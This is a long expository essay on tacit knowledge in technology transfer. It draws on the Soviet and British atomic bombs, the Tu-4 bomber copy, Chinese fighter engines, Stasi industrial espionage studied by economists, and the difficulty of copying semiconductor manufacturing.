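The best evidence on beginners comes from the countries that followed the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test at the Trinity site in New Mexico. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi stress that Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and that Stalin gave them top priority. Yuli Khariton's design team was already working on its own bomb but decided that a copy would be safer.

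No member of the Manhattan Project joined the Soviet team, so it had nobody to ask about the documents. When Khariton requested seventy people for the new laboratory, he had to explain why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that the information from Fuchs had not much reduced the experimental work, because his team "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". In 1948 the government put an experienced mechanical engineer in charge of the engineering, at which the scientists were amateurs. The bomb exploded in August 1949, four years after the documents arrived.

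Khariton's account needs some discounting because he published it in 1993, when retired intelligence officers were claiming much of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Some of the repetition was also deliberate, since papers from a spy may be wrong or planted, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, suspected a trick. The four years also include building an entire plutonium industry, so they do not measure the difficulty of the design alone. The team's own design is a better guide. It was lighter and more powerful than the copy, and they tested it in 1951. The historian David Holloway estimated that without espionage the first Soviet bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952. By these dates, the stolen design saved two or three years. Much of the saving probably came from knowing which approach had worked, so the Soviet team could pursue fewer alternatives at once than the Americans had.

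Britain had both the information and the people. About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. After an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs was the most helpful, because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and he alone had taken papers away.

Even so, the British bomb took five years. The veterans could describe the finished object clearly, but they had not taken part in every stage of making it, and the detailed results of many experiments had stayed in America. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people besides its industrial workers, over a thousand of them on the weapon. The British also worried about the safety of carrying the American design in an aircraft, and in 1950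 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed it.

It is awkward for anyone who puts people above documents that Britain, with its veterans, took longer than the Soviet Union did with papers alone. The likeliest explanation is priority. Stalin's project had first call on everything, whereas British ministries and other bodies were slow to release skilled staff. The same difficulty affects any comparison of the dates that MacKenzie gives for the early programmes:

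| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Personal help from an earlier team | Tried to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Every later country took longer than the United States to build a nuclear weapon, although more information was available each time. But none could spend as freely as the United States had in wartime, and all had to produce their own nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how many months or years of the delay came from missing skill.

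The early failures of the Livermore laboratory in California are better evidence that new designs are difficult than that documents are useless, because its designers chose not to copy what Los Alamos had done. The American government founded Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, with access to the older laboratory's documents and to the national stock of nuclear material. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, one of which left its tower standing, and it had no success until 1955. The first tests of the foreign programmes, by contrast, all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as a point against any strong version of their view.

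Pakistan is a better example for those who stress tacit knowledge. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a bomb that had worked in a Chinese test, but that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. One official remarked that having the cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but it still had no bomb in 1991, some fifteen years after it started. One assessment identified a lack of skilled people as the programme's critical weakness. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route.

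### Can a country forget how to make a weapon?

If a skill survives only through practice, a country that stops practising can lose it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that after a gap of perhaps two generations nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". The documents would survive, but engineers would have to work out again how to use them, and that might take long enough for inspectors to notice. They cautioned that people would still know the weapon was possible, that related industries would preserve some of the skills, and that a government willing to accept a crude device might find a shorter way.

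They also thought that some knowledge could be forgotten by accident. The United States stopped testing in 1992. In 1993, Los Alamos gathered 22 current and retired staff to discuss its future, and one of them predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads, which a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish one type of warhead, it needed more Fogbank, but the old production line was gone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Engineers built a new facility and followed the historical process as closely as they could, but the product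 was not right. The problem delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost $69 million.

Los Alamos later explained that the problem was an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The finished material needed it, but modern purification removed it. As with the lead in Collins's lasers, nobody had known that the impurity mattered, including the original workers, so better interviews with the retiring staff would not have revealed it. The engineers discovered its role by analysis, and they now understand the material better than the people who first made it.

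The broader loss of weapons knowledge has been slower. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) draws on an anthropologist's six years among the staff of Los Alamos. Some joked that they were dinosaurs, and a senior engineer asked how to "save a dying culture". But almost fifteen years after the last test, with many of the most experienced designers gone, the weapons programmes were doing remarkably well. Congress was paying several billion dollars a year for simulations and experiments to replace testing, and nobody had openly challenged the weapons' reliability.

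Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, offers a reason to expect such resilience. In his view, people rebuild tacit knowledge through their exchanges with one another, so it is not a fixed stock that shrinks as they retire. If he is right, a laboratory can replace much of what it loses as long as it keeps a community working on related problems. The American community never dispersed, so its experience does not test MacKenzie and Spinardi's main claim. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

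### Slower, but seldom stopped

Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, assessed the same history for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He concluded that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that this lack, which he called a "show slower", is unlikely to stop it. He considered the delay valuable because it gives other governments time to discover the programme and respond.

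One way round the problem is to learn from another country's successful test that the task is possible. France had doubted that any country but a superpower could build a bomb until Britain did so in 1952. The same effect may help explain why three of the four countries that followed America from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb made the step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi also suspect that this step needs less tacit knowledge.

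Machines can also take over work that once required skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Buying equipment does not always remove the need for skill, however, as staff in the Iraqi programme still had to learn to use what they had bought.

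Countries have most often sent their own people abroad to learn. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of their programmes, but many had trained their first generation of scientists in foreign laboratories, usually for the stated purpose of peaceful energy. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne in the United States. After the Cold War, Western governments paid Russian weapons scientists to stay at home, while Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. Iran's engineers learned other things by trial and error. They lost many enrichment centrifuges before they traced the fault to a careless habit among the assembly technicians. The problem delayed them by perhaps some weeks.

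Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and later dismantled them. It is hard to name a government that badly wanted the bomb, pursued it for decades without outside interference, and failed for lack of know-how. This does not quite prove that determined governments can acquire the know-how, because we tend to call a government determined after it has succeeded. Libya may be the best counterexample. It bought equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have used it. But Libya gave up its programme in a diplomatic settlement before this could be tested.

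### The bomber that Stalin copied

While Khariton's team was copying the American bomb, Soviet engineers were copying the B-29, the plane that had dropped it. In 1944 three B-29s landed intact in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to reproduce the B-29 within about two years. The engineers took one aircraft apart, used another for flight training and kept the third as a reference.

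Soviet engineers had a complete B-29, which was more than Fuchs could supply, but they did not have the factories that made its parts. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch but Soviet mills rolled metric sizes, so the engineers had to choose a new thickness for part after part, balancing strength against weight. Instead of copying the engine, they used a Soviet one from a bureau that had been building American Wright engines under licence since the 1930s. They also fitted Soviet cannon. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and was only slightly heavier than the original. Soviet factories built about 850 of them, and in 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet air drop of an atomic bomb.

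The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, is probably the most impressive case of reverse engineering in the history of aviation. It depended on an industry that already made large aircraft and powerful engines. Hundreds of suppliers also had to learn to make new instruments, alloys and electrical systems, and they kept those skills afterwards. The bomber itself was soon out of date. By 1951 Soviet-built MiG-15 jets were shooting down B-29s over Korea. The MiG-15's engine was developed from Rolls-Royce engines that the British government had allowed the Soviet Union to buy in 1946.

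### Are modern weapons too complex to copy?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that using stolen designs to build weapons has become much harder. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that military latecomers have Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness, and some thought that globalisation and computer hacking had increased it. Gilli and Gilli reply that copying helps latecomers only if they can acquire the necessary industrial base fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads. They believe that rising complexity has undermined both conditions.

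By Gilli and Gilli's figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each added component can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Software has grown even more, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. Self-taught mechanics could build the aircraft engines of the 1910s in their own workshops, but only a handful of firms in the world can make a modern jet engine, in which an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. The knowledge of how to make everything work together has become more tacit and organisational, and hackers cannot download it. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line Gilli and Gilli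 quote in War on the Rocks.

The component figures are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as a component. Soviet engineers are said to have catalogued about 105,000 parts in the B-29, which would make the increase since 1945 only threefold. The growth in software is harder to dispute, and the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had no software to reproduce.

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rivalries. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with steam turbines and heavy guns of a single size, which outclassed every older ship. Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909 and went on to challenge British naval superiority, though its first class of these ships had smaller guns and no turbines. Most of Japan's warships in 1905 were British-made, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than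 their British counterparts.

Gilli and Gilli's modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had foreign suppliers, a huge commercial economy and the most extensive cyber espionage of any country. But when its J-20 entered service in 2017, they judged that it still did not equal the F-22.

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, objected that the two cases are not alike. The *Dreadnought* was an architectural innovation, a new arrangement of existing components. Germany already made big guns, armour and warships, so it mainly needed to see how they were arranged. The F-22, by contrast, required components that nobody else could make. Germany's success may therefore reflect the kind of innovation rather than the period.

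In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli acknowledged that Farley had raised valid points. In a second part of their reply, they emphasised how little error a modern aircraft tolerates. A failure rate of 0.1 percent is too high for the engine of a single-engine fighter. They added that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth, and had engine trouble even with the J-15, an older fighter. These points support their account of China better than they support the comparison, because two cases that differ in both period and kind cannot show which difference mattered. The Tu-4, which was full of components new to Soviet industry, also suggests that a strong state in the 1940s could still copy more than the arrangement of parts.

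The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy, and that weapons could become more "lootable" as they drew more on commercial technology. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the same journal that includes a reply by Gilli and Gilli. Horowitz's earlier view fits some weapons very well, such as the small attack drones that Russia and Ukraine have each learned to make in enormous numbers since 2022, largely from parts anyone can buy. Gilli and Gilli's thesis concerns the most advanced submarines and aircraft, and it has little bearing on a war in which cheaper weapons do much of the damage.

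### Chinese fighters and engines since 2019

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China would not easily match America's advanced weapons "any time soon". China has since moved faster in aircraft than that suggests. By 2025 outside estimates put its J-20 fleet at around 300, well above the number of F-22s the United States ever put into service. China had also begun flying a second stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults, and had been test-flying two new tailless combat aircraft since December 2024. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots in Chinese-built J-10s shot down at least one of the Indian air force's French-made Rafales, according to American officials.

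Foreign technology contributed greatly to this. In *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), MITRE, a research organisation that works for the American government, describes Chinese military development as mainly "absorptive", meaning that the armed forces buy foreign systems, take them apart, steal designs and draw on civilian industry. MITRE credits much of China's current strength to this strategy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying no longer saves time or money, but easier to reconcile with the narrower claim that a copier gains the most where its own industry is already strong.

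The narrower claim has held up best for jet engines. A jet fighter's turbine blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and manufacturers learn how long the blades last only by running engines for thousands of hours and examining what fails. Stolen drawings show the shape of a blade but not the many adjustments to casting and coating that make one batch last longer than another. *Powering Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the countries that make these engines built up their expertise over decades.

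China began work on its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s. The J-20 first flew in 2011, and for years most J-20s had Russian engines. By 2022 the WS-10 had replaced them, according to *Weapons of woe*, but it was less durable and gave the aircraft only a limited ability to fly supersonically without an afterburner. Using an afterburner makes a stealthy plane much easier to detect. A more powerful engine, the WS-15, is supposed to fix these problems. China has been testing it on the J-20 for several years, and outsiders do not know how many aircraft in service have it.

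Lack of the know-how that Gilli and Gilli describe held China back for about thirty years in this one component. The J-20 could still fly because Russia was willing to sell China the engines it could not yet make. A seller of finished engines does not have to teach the buyer how to build them, and the buyer can train pilots and improve the rest of the aircraft while its own engineers catch up.

Some American commentators now see the United States' advantage in operational experience. An article in 19FortyFive argues that China can build stealth fighters quickly but cannot quickly gain experience of using them, including commanding in combat and routinely operating jointly with other forces. This experience is a form of organisational knowledge, and China has had few chances to acquire it since its last major war, in 1979.

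## Does industrial espionage pay?

Industrial secrets are worth stealing only if they make factories more productive than they would otherwise have been. This is a stricter test than atomic spying has to meet, because a government that wants a bomb will pay almost anything for a stolen design. Spies seldom leave records good enough to check whether industrial spying passes the test. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is an exception, because it logged what its informants in the West delivered and the database survived the fall of the regime by luck. Glitz and Meyersson used the database to estimate what the spying was worth.

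### What the Stasi collected

Between 1968 and 1989 the Stasi logged 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants. Most of the informants in the West were salaried employees, typically engineers or science graduates in mid-level jobs. Half of the sources delivered four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. East German companies could submit wish lists, and the Stasi had a branch office on the premises of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena. These companies were better placed than most thieves because an engineer who could not understand a document could at least request more.

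Stasi evaluators described each item with keywords, usually about five. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched just over half of them to one or more of 16 industries. An item tagged "optoelectronics" and "crystal growing", for example, counted towards both electronics and chemicals. They assigned 151,627 items to industries this way, about 100,000 of which concerned computers and electronics.

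They then tested whether the industries that received more secrets caught up faster with their West German counterparts. For each industry they estimated

Δ ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ (S / Y) + η P − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + industry and year effects

where A_W and A_E are total factor productivity (TFP) in West and East. The left-hand side is the change in the gap over the next three years. S is the number of items received in the previous three years, and Y is the East German industry's output in millions of euros. P is the difference in patenting between the two countries, a stand-in for ordinary research. The θ term allows for the tendency of industries that are further behind to catch up faster. If spying helped, ρ should be negative.

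In the version published in 2020, Glitz and Meyersson estimated ρ at −0.052. This means that an industry that received one standard deviation more items (1.4 per million euros of output) narrowed its gap with West Germany by about 7 percent over three years.

### Informants who stopped reporting

The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, or to those that were falling behind. Either would distort the estimate. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow of secrets that the Stasi had not chosen, and used cases where informants stopped reporting. Some had probably retired or lost their jobs, and others were in danger of exposure. The economists calculated what the most productive of these informants would have sent if they had continued, and used the shortfall to predict how much information each industry received later. The estimated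 effect of spying was about −0.12, more than twice as large as the estimate made without this method.

This natural experiment is weaker than it sounds. Its results would be misleading if West German counterintelligence had concentrated on industries that were about to advance, although the economists found no sign of that. More seriously, the online appendix to the published version shows that the estimate has the wrong sign with one-year periods instead of three-year ones, and that with five-year periods the departures no longer predict the flow of secrets.

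The placebo tests in the 2017 working paper are more reassuring. If the number of stolen secrets merely reflected how inventive a West German industry was, it should also be related to West Germany's lead over countries that never saw the secrets. Glitz and Meyersson checked 18 developed countries and found no significant narrowing of the gap with any of them. A few of the individual estimates, including the one for the United States, were as large as East Germany's but much less certain, so the test is more convincing for the 18 countries as a group. Spying also had no detectable effect on West German productivity, so the gap narrowed because East German factories improved.

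The result depends on how one measures the flow of secrets. When the economists divide it by the number of workers instead of by output, the effect shrinks to a third of its size and could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that spying helped than to trust any particular estimate of how much.

### Why the headline figure changed

Glitz and Meyersson's most important estimate, given in the abstract of the published version, is that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity being about 15 percent higher than it would have been without the spying.

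The 2017 working paper gives a much smaller figure, a gap "6.3 percentage points larger" without espionage. Part of the difference comes from the units. West German TFP was 2.89 times East German TFP in 1989, and in the simulation this rises to about 3.07. The ratio therefore increases by 6.3 percent, rather than the gap growing by 6.3 percentage points. In the published figure's terms, the East–West ratio would have been 5.9 percent lower.

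The published estimate is still more than twice as large, and the regression cannot be the reason, because ρ had barely moved from its 2017 value of −0.049. The simulation is the likelier cause. In 2017 the economists used a smaller effect, 0.027, which they had obtained by looking at East German growth alone. They also assumed that without spies East Germany would have done more research of its own. Using the published estimates instead, with an average inflow of 1.5 items per million euros and a catch-up rate θ of 0.564, gives a long-run effect of roughly

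1.5 × 0.052 / 0.564 ≈ 0.14

in logarithms, or about 13 percent. Another version of the working paper, which the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* summarises, has 9.5 percent. All these figures come from the same archive, and they differ mainly in what the economists assumed East Germany would have done without it.

For electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, the best-documented estimate is from the 2017 working paper. West German total factor productivity in electronics was 376 percent higher than East German in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. Without espionage, the 1989 gap would have been 562 percent. Spying thus made East German electronics about 28 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, but the gap with West Germany still widened. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, cites a figure of 41 percent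 from another version of the paper.

### Which secrets were useful

From 1980 the Stasi's evaluators graded many of the items, and they gave 2.8 percent of the graded items the top mark, "very valuable". In the 2017 estimates, one of these did roughly seventy times as much to narrow the gap as an average item. Items in the next two grades, which made up nine-tenths of the total, had no detectable effect. This could be because most documents lacked something the reader needed, or because most contained little of interest. The grades are also an imperfect guide, since items marked as being of low value seem to have helped a little.

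The differences between industries are harder to explain without absorptive capacity. In the quarter of cases where East German productivity was closest to West Germany's, each item had about twelve times the effect it had in the quarter furthest behind, where the effect could have been zero. Apparently, only engineers who were nearly as good as their West German counterparts could fill the gaps in a stolen document. Electronics was further behind than the average industry, so the Stasi was sending most of its material to people who were poorly placed to use it. The simulation for electronics assumes that an item was worth the same in every industry, so the 28 percent is probably too high.

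Stolen knowledge also displaced domestic research. An industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output later filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros, half the East German average. Some of this may reflect a reluctance to patent other people's inventions. But if engineers did less research, they also had less practice solving the problems that stolen documents leave open. The Stasi counted the displacement as a benefit and estimated that it had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending.

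### The megabit chip

Historians who have worked in the same archives are much less impressed. Kristie Macrakis, whose book *Seduced by Secrets* Glitz and Meyersson discuss, concluded that the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately failed because secrecy conflicted with the openness science needs and because money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. Her best example is the memory chip that was meant to prove East Germany could keep up with Japan.

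In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip, which stores about a million bits. In May 1988 an informant codenamed "Zelter" delivered information on how to manufacture highly integrated circuits, and a sample memory chip followed in June. In early September another informant, "Joker", obtained the technology for the megabit chip itself. That month Biermann presented the first East German samples to Erich Honecker, the country's leader. Japanese firms had by then been mass-producing such chips for about two years, and East Germany had still not done so when the state collapsed.

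*Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) centers on Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics salesman who became one of the Stasi's best buyers of forbidden technology. He obtained chip and microprocessor designs from Toshiba, but Zatlin argues that they made no difference because East German industry could not use them. In July 1985 he was negotiating to buy some 50,000 simpler memory chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which agreed to print an East German maker's name on them. The Koreans wanted about 3 marks a chip, while the East German producer charged about 6. During the talks, a colleague let slip that the real purpose was to "save face before the Politburo".

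The spying also suffered from the problems of the economy it was meant to rescue. Ronneberger's Soviet-made car once broke down on the motorway at nightfall with 60,000 Deutsche Marks' worth of smuggled components in the boot, and he had to accept a tow from a stranger in a BMW with diplomatic plates. His superiors spent a lot of time trying to work out whether he was a double agent. When a new Western supplier delivered embargoed goods promptly, his case officer took this as a sign that a foreign intelligence service was behind it.

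### Both readings can be true

Glitz and Meyersson, both economists, compare East Germany with what it would have been without spies, while Macrakis and Zatlin compare it with the West, which it was trying to catch. Spying can make a country 15 percent more productive and still leave it only about a third as productive as its neighbour. The two economists also average over 16 industries, many of which made things like polyester fibre. Output of the fibre rose along with the number of Stasi items about it. Historians have written more about computer chips, where East Germany's ambitions were greatest and its factories were furthest behind.

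The economists' case is less secure on whether the spying was good value. The American Economic Association's summary puts the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year, while the last head of the foreign intelligence service put its annual operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. That budget excludes the billions that the government spent on factories to use what the spies brought home. Even the Stasi, which had a strong incentive to exaggerate, claimed benefits of just over 1.5 billion East German marks a year in the late 1980s. At the unofficial exchange rate, this was about 350 million Deutsche Marks, a twentieth of what Glitz and Meyersson estimated in 2017.

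The chip is also an imperfect example of missing tacit knowledge, because the Western embargo kept East Germany from freely buying the machines and materials that chip factories needed. Its engineers might have failed even with a Toshiba team working beside them. The case does show that a design, a sample and some manufacturing documents were not enough.

### German papers in Allied hands

The Western Allies had none of the Stasi's difficulties when they set out to take German technology in 1945. Having won the war, they could send investigators into factories and laboratories to question the staff and copy whatever they liked. The American government microfilmed enormous quantities of documents and sold reports cheaply to any firm that wanted them, making this one of the largest and most open transfers of explicit knowledge.

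In *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), the historian Douglas O'Reagan found that the papers from these programmes disappointed many of the businesses they were supposed to benefit. A report might describe a chemical process accurately and still leave a reader unable to run it. Firms did better when they sent their own specialists to see the German plant at work, or hired the Germans who had run it. O'Reagan argues that businessmen and officials learned from this experience to think of "know-how" as separate from the documents and as something they would have to get from people.

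A country can also recruit the engineers who have the knowledge, as France did to build its first successful jet engine. The French government hired Hermann Oestrich, who had led jet engine development at BMW, and a large group of his engineers. They designed the Atar, later versions of which powered the Mirage fighters. The tape recorder reached America through Jack Mullin, an army engineer who shipped home two German machines and fifty reels of tape, rebuilt the electronics himself and demonstrated the result in 1946. He had no German engineers to ask, but he had working machines and knew enough about audio to improve them. By 1948 Ampex, a small Californian company, was selling its own version.

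Not everyone was disappointed. Another historian, John Gimbel, thought the total value of what the Americans and British took might have been close to the 10 billion dollars the Soviet government alleged in 1947. Firms that already knew a field well may have learned a great deal from a single figure in a report, and they had little reason to tell anyone. As in East Germany, the collection as a whole could be valuable even if the average document was nearly worthless.

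### What victims lose and thieves gain

The more recent *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines the effect on victims, using 164 publicly known cases of spying on American firms. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years. Firms whose secrets the thief failed to pass on had no such decline, which is good evidence that the theft itself caused it. However, cases that reach the courts or the newspapers are unlikely to be typical.

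The thieves' gains are much harder to find. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40 percent over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of the world market rose as a result. World exports in those industries fell by 10 percent. They are less sure of these results than of those for individual firms, because Chinese exports also grew in industries where the spying had failed. Export figures would also not include sales by a Chinese company that used stolen technology to replace American goods in China.

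The losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where the important technology is already well established. A stolen document is probably most useful for such mature techniques. Some of the secrets took no technical skill to use. For example, a manager at the Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave a local competitor the company's pricing strategy, and the competitor used it to undercut Orbit.

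## Why is chipmaking hard to copy?

East Germany's engineers had a sample of the megabit chip and papers on how to make it, but they never reached mass production. A chip's design is only a small part of what a rival needs, because most of the difficulty is in manufacturing.

A chipmaker starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, print a pattern in the resist by shining light through a mask, and etch away the parts of the film that the resist leaves exposed. Other steps implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. An advanced chip takes about 1,000 steps and about three months to make. Engineers take measurements along the way, but they can't tell whether a chip works until they test it at the end.

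Suppose that each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The yield, or the share of chips that work, is then

Y = pⁿ

If a factory makes chips in 1,000 steps that each succeed 99.9 percent of the time, about 37 percent of its chips will work. If another factory's steps each succeed 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent will. Someone watching a single machine could hardly tell the two factories apart, but the second gets nearly two and a half times as many working chips from the same number of wafers. To catch up, the first has to remove nine-tenths of its remaining faults at every step, and most of these will be faults that nobody foresaw.

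Factories usually work with a related formula that allows for the size of the chip:

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 percent of phone chips of one square centimetre work, but only 45 percent of AI processors of eight. With 0.3 defects the figures are 74 and 9 percent. Designers add spare circuits so that the maker can still sell some faulty chips, which makes the real numbers less brutal. Still, a factory that makes phone chips at a profit may be nowhere near good enough for AI processors.

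Many of the faults come from details that a recipe leaves out. The recipe for an etching step lists the gases, pressure, electrical power and time. As the machine runs, residue builds up on the chamber walls and alters the reaction, so the same settings cut a slightly different trench at the end of the week than at the start. Cleaning the chamber changes the result again, so technicians run dummy wafers through it before real ones. Two machines of the same model also behave a little differently. Modern factories record much of this in databases, which a thief can copy, but the records describe each factory's own machines.

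Mistakes are also expensive. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new plant at around $20 billion, and the owner has to pay for it whether or not the chips work.

### Copy Exactly

Intel ran into the same problem when it moved processes between its own factories. In the 1980s its development engineers would hand over a working process, and the new plant would change it, perhaps by buying newer machines or adjusting a setting that looked easy to improve. Yields fell and took a long time to recover. Intel responded with a rule called Copy Exactly, which required a new factory to reproduce everything that might affect the process unless this was physically impossible. That included the machine models, settings, chemicals, pipework and, by popular account, the paint on the walls. An engineer who found an improvement had to get the other factories to adopt it too.

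Intel needed this rule because it did not know which details mattered. If it had known, it could have copied only those and let each plant decide the rest, such as the paint. Collins's laser builders likewise copied a metal frame without knowing that it shortened a lead. Intel also had engineers from the new plant first spend months working at the old one.

A thief cannot easily apply the rule, because it requires free access to the original building. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of stealing blueprints and designs to replicate an entire chip plant in China, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. The executive denied it.

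Copy Exactly is also no help with a process that does not yet work anywhere. Intel had planned its 10-nanometre generation for 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. (These labels are names for successive generations, and for processors they no longer measure any part of the chip. Smaller numbers are newer.)

### The learning curve

Chipmakers find most of the missing details by making chips. Economists call the resulting fall in costs learning by doing and usually describe it with a curve:

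c(N) = c₁ N^(−b)

where N is accumulated experience, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate the learning exponent b at 0.364 for chip factories, which means that costs fall 22.3 percent each time cumulative output doubles. A wafer that costs $10,000 to process would cost $7,770 after one doubling, $6,037 after two and $4,691 after three. A factory may go from 1,000 wafers to 2,000 in weeks, while going from one million to two million can take years, so a late starter's costs should fall much faster than the leader's.

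The doubling refers to experience, which in this study is more than a firm's own output. The economists define it as

H = 1 + Y_own + 0.18 Y_other + 0.14 Y_world

Y_own is the number of wafers a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) has produced in a given technology. Y_other is the number it has produced in other technologies, and Y_world is the number that foundries in other countries have produced in the given technology. A foundry learns about a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own. But foreign foundries together have often made more than seven times as many wafers as a latecomer has, so most of the latecomer's experience may come from them.

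For example, suppose a leader has made a million wafers in some technology and a foreign follower has made 10,000. If the follower learned only from its own work, its costs would be 100^0.364, or about 5.3 times the leader's. If each of the leader's wafers also counts as 0.14 of the follower's own, the follower has the equivalent of roughly 150,000 wafers of experience, and its costs are about twice the leader's. This estimate ignores wages, subsidies and experience with other chips, but it suggests how much access to foreign know-how could lower a country's costs.

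### Where the estimate comes from

Goldberg and her co-authors used 17,089 quarterly survey responses from 2004 to 2019. The respondents were companies that design chips but have no factories, and they reported what they paid foundries for wafers. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers such companies buy worldwide and gives the country of each foundry but not its name. Goldberg and her co-authors left out memory chips. They had no data on costs, so they inferred costs from prices, using a model of how foundries compete.

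The evidence for learning across borders comes from prices when a new country starts making a type of chip. Taiwan and Japan were early producers of 90-nanometre chips, and their prices started high and fell steeply. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. If the economists assume that foundries learn only from their own output of each technology, the flat Chinese prices lower the estimated learning rate to 4.5 percent. The estimate rises to 12.4 percent if foundries can also learn from their other products, and to 22.3 percent if they can learn from foreign producers as well. The last figure is close to older estimates for memory chips and to what people in the industry believe.

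A low opening price could also reflect subsidies, which the Chinese government may have paid until its foundries became competitive. Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they point out that every follower country in their data entered at a lower price than the leaders, which makes an explanation specific to China less likely. The weight on foreign wafers is also imprecise, since values from about 0.02 to 0.25 would fit the data.

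A bigger problem for studying tacit knowledge is that the measure of foreign learning includes gains from better machinery. A foundry that adopts a technology five years late buys machines that the pioneers have already helped to debug, so it benefits from their experience without meeting them, much as a buyer of one of the Canadian lasers did.

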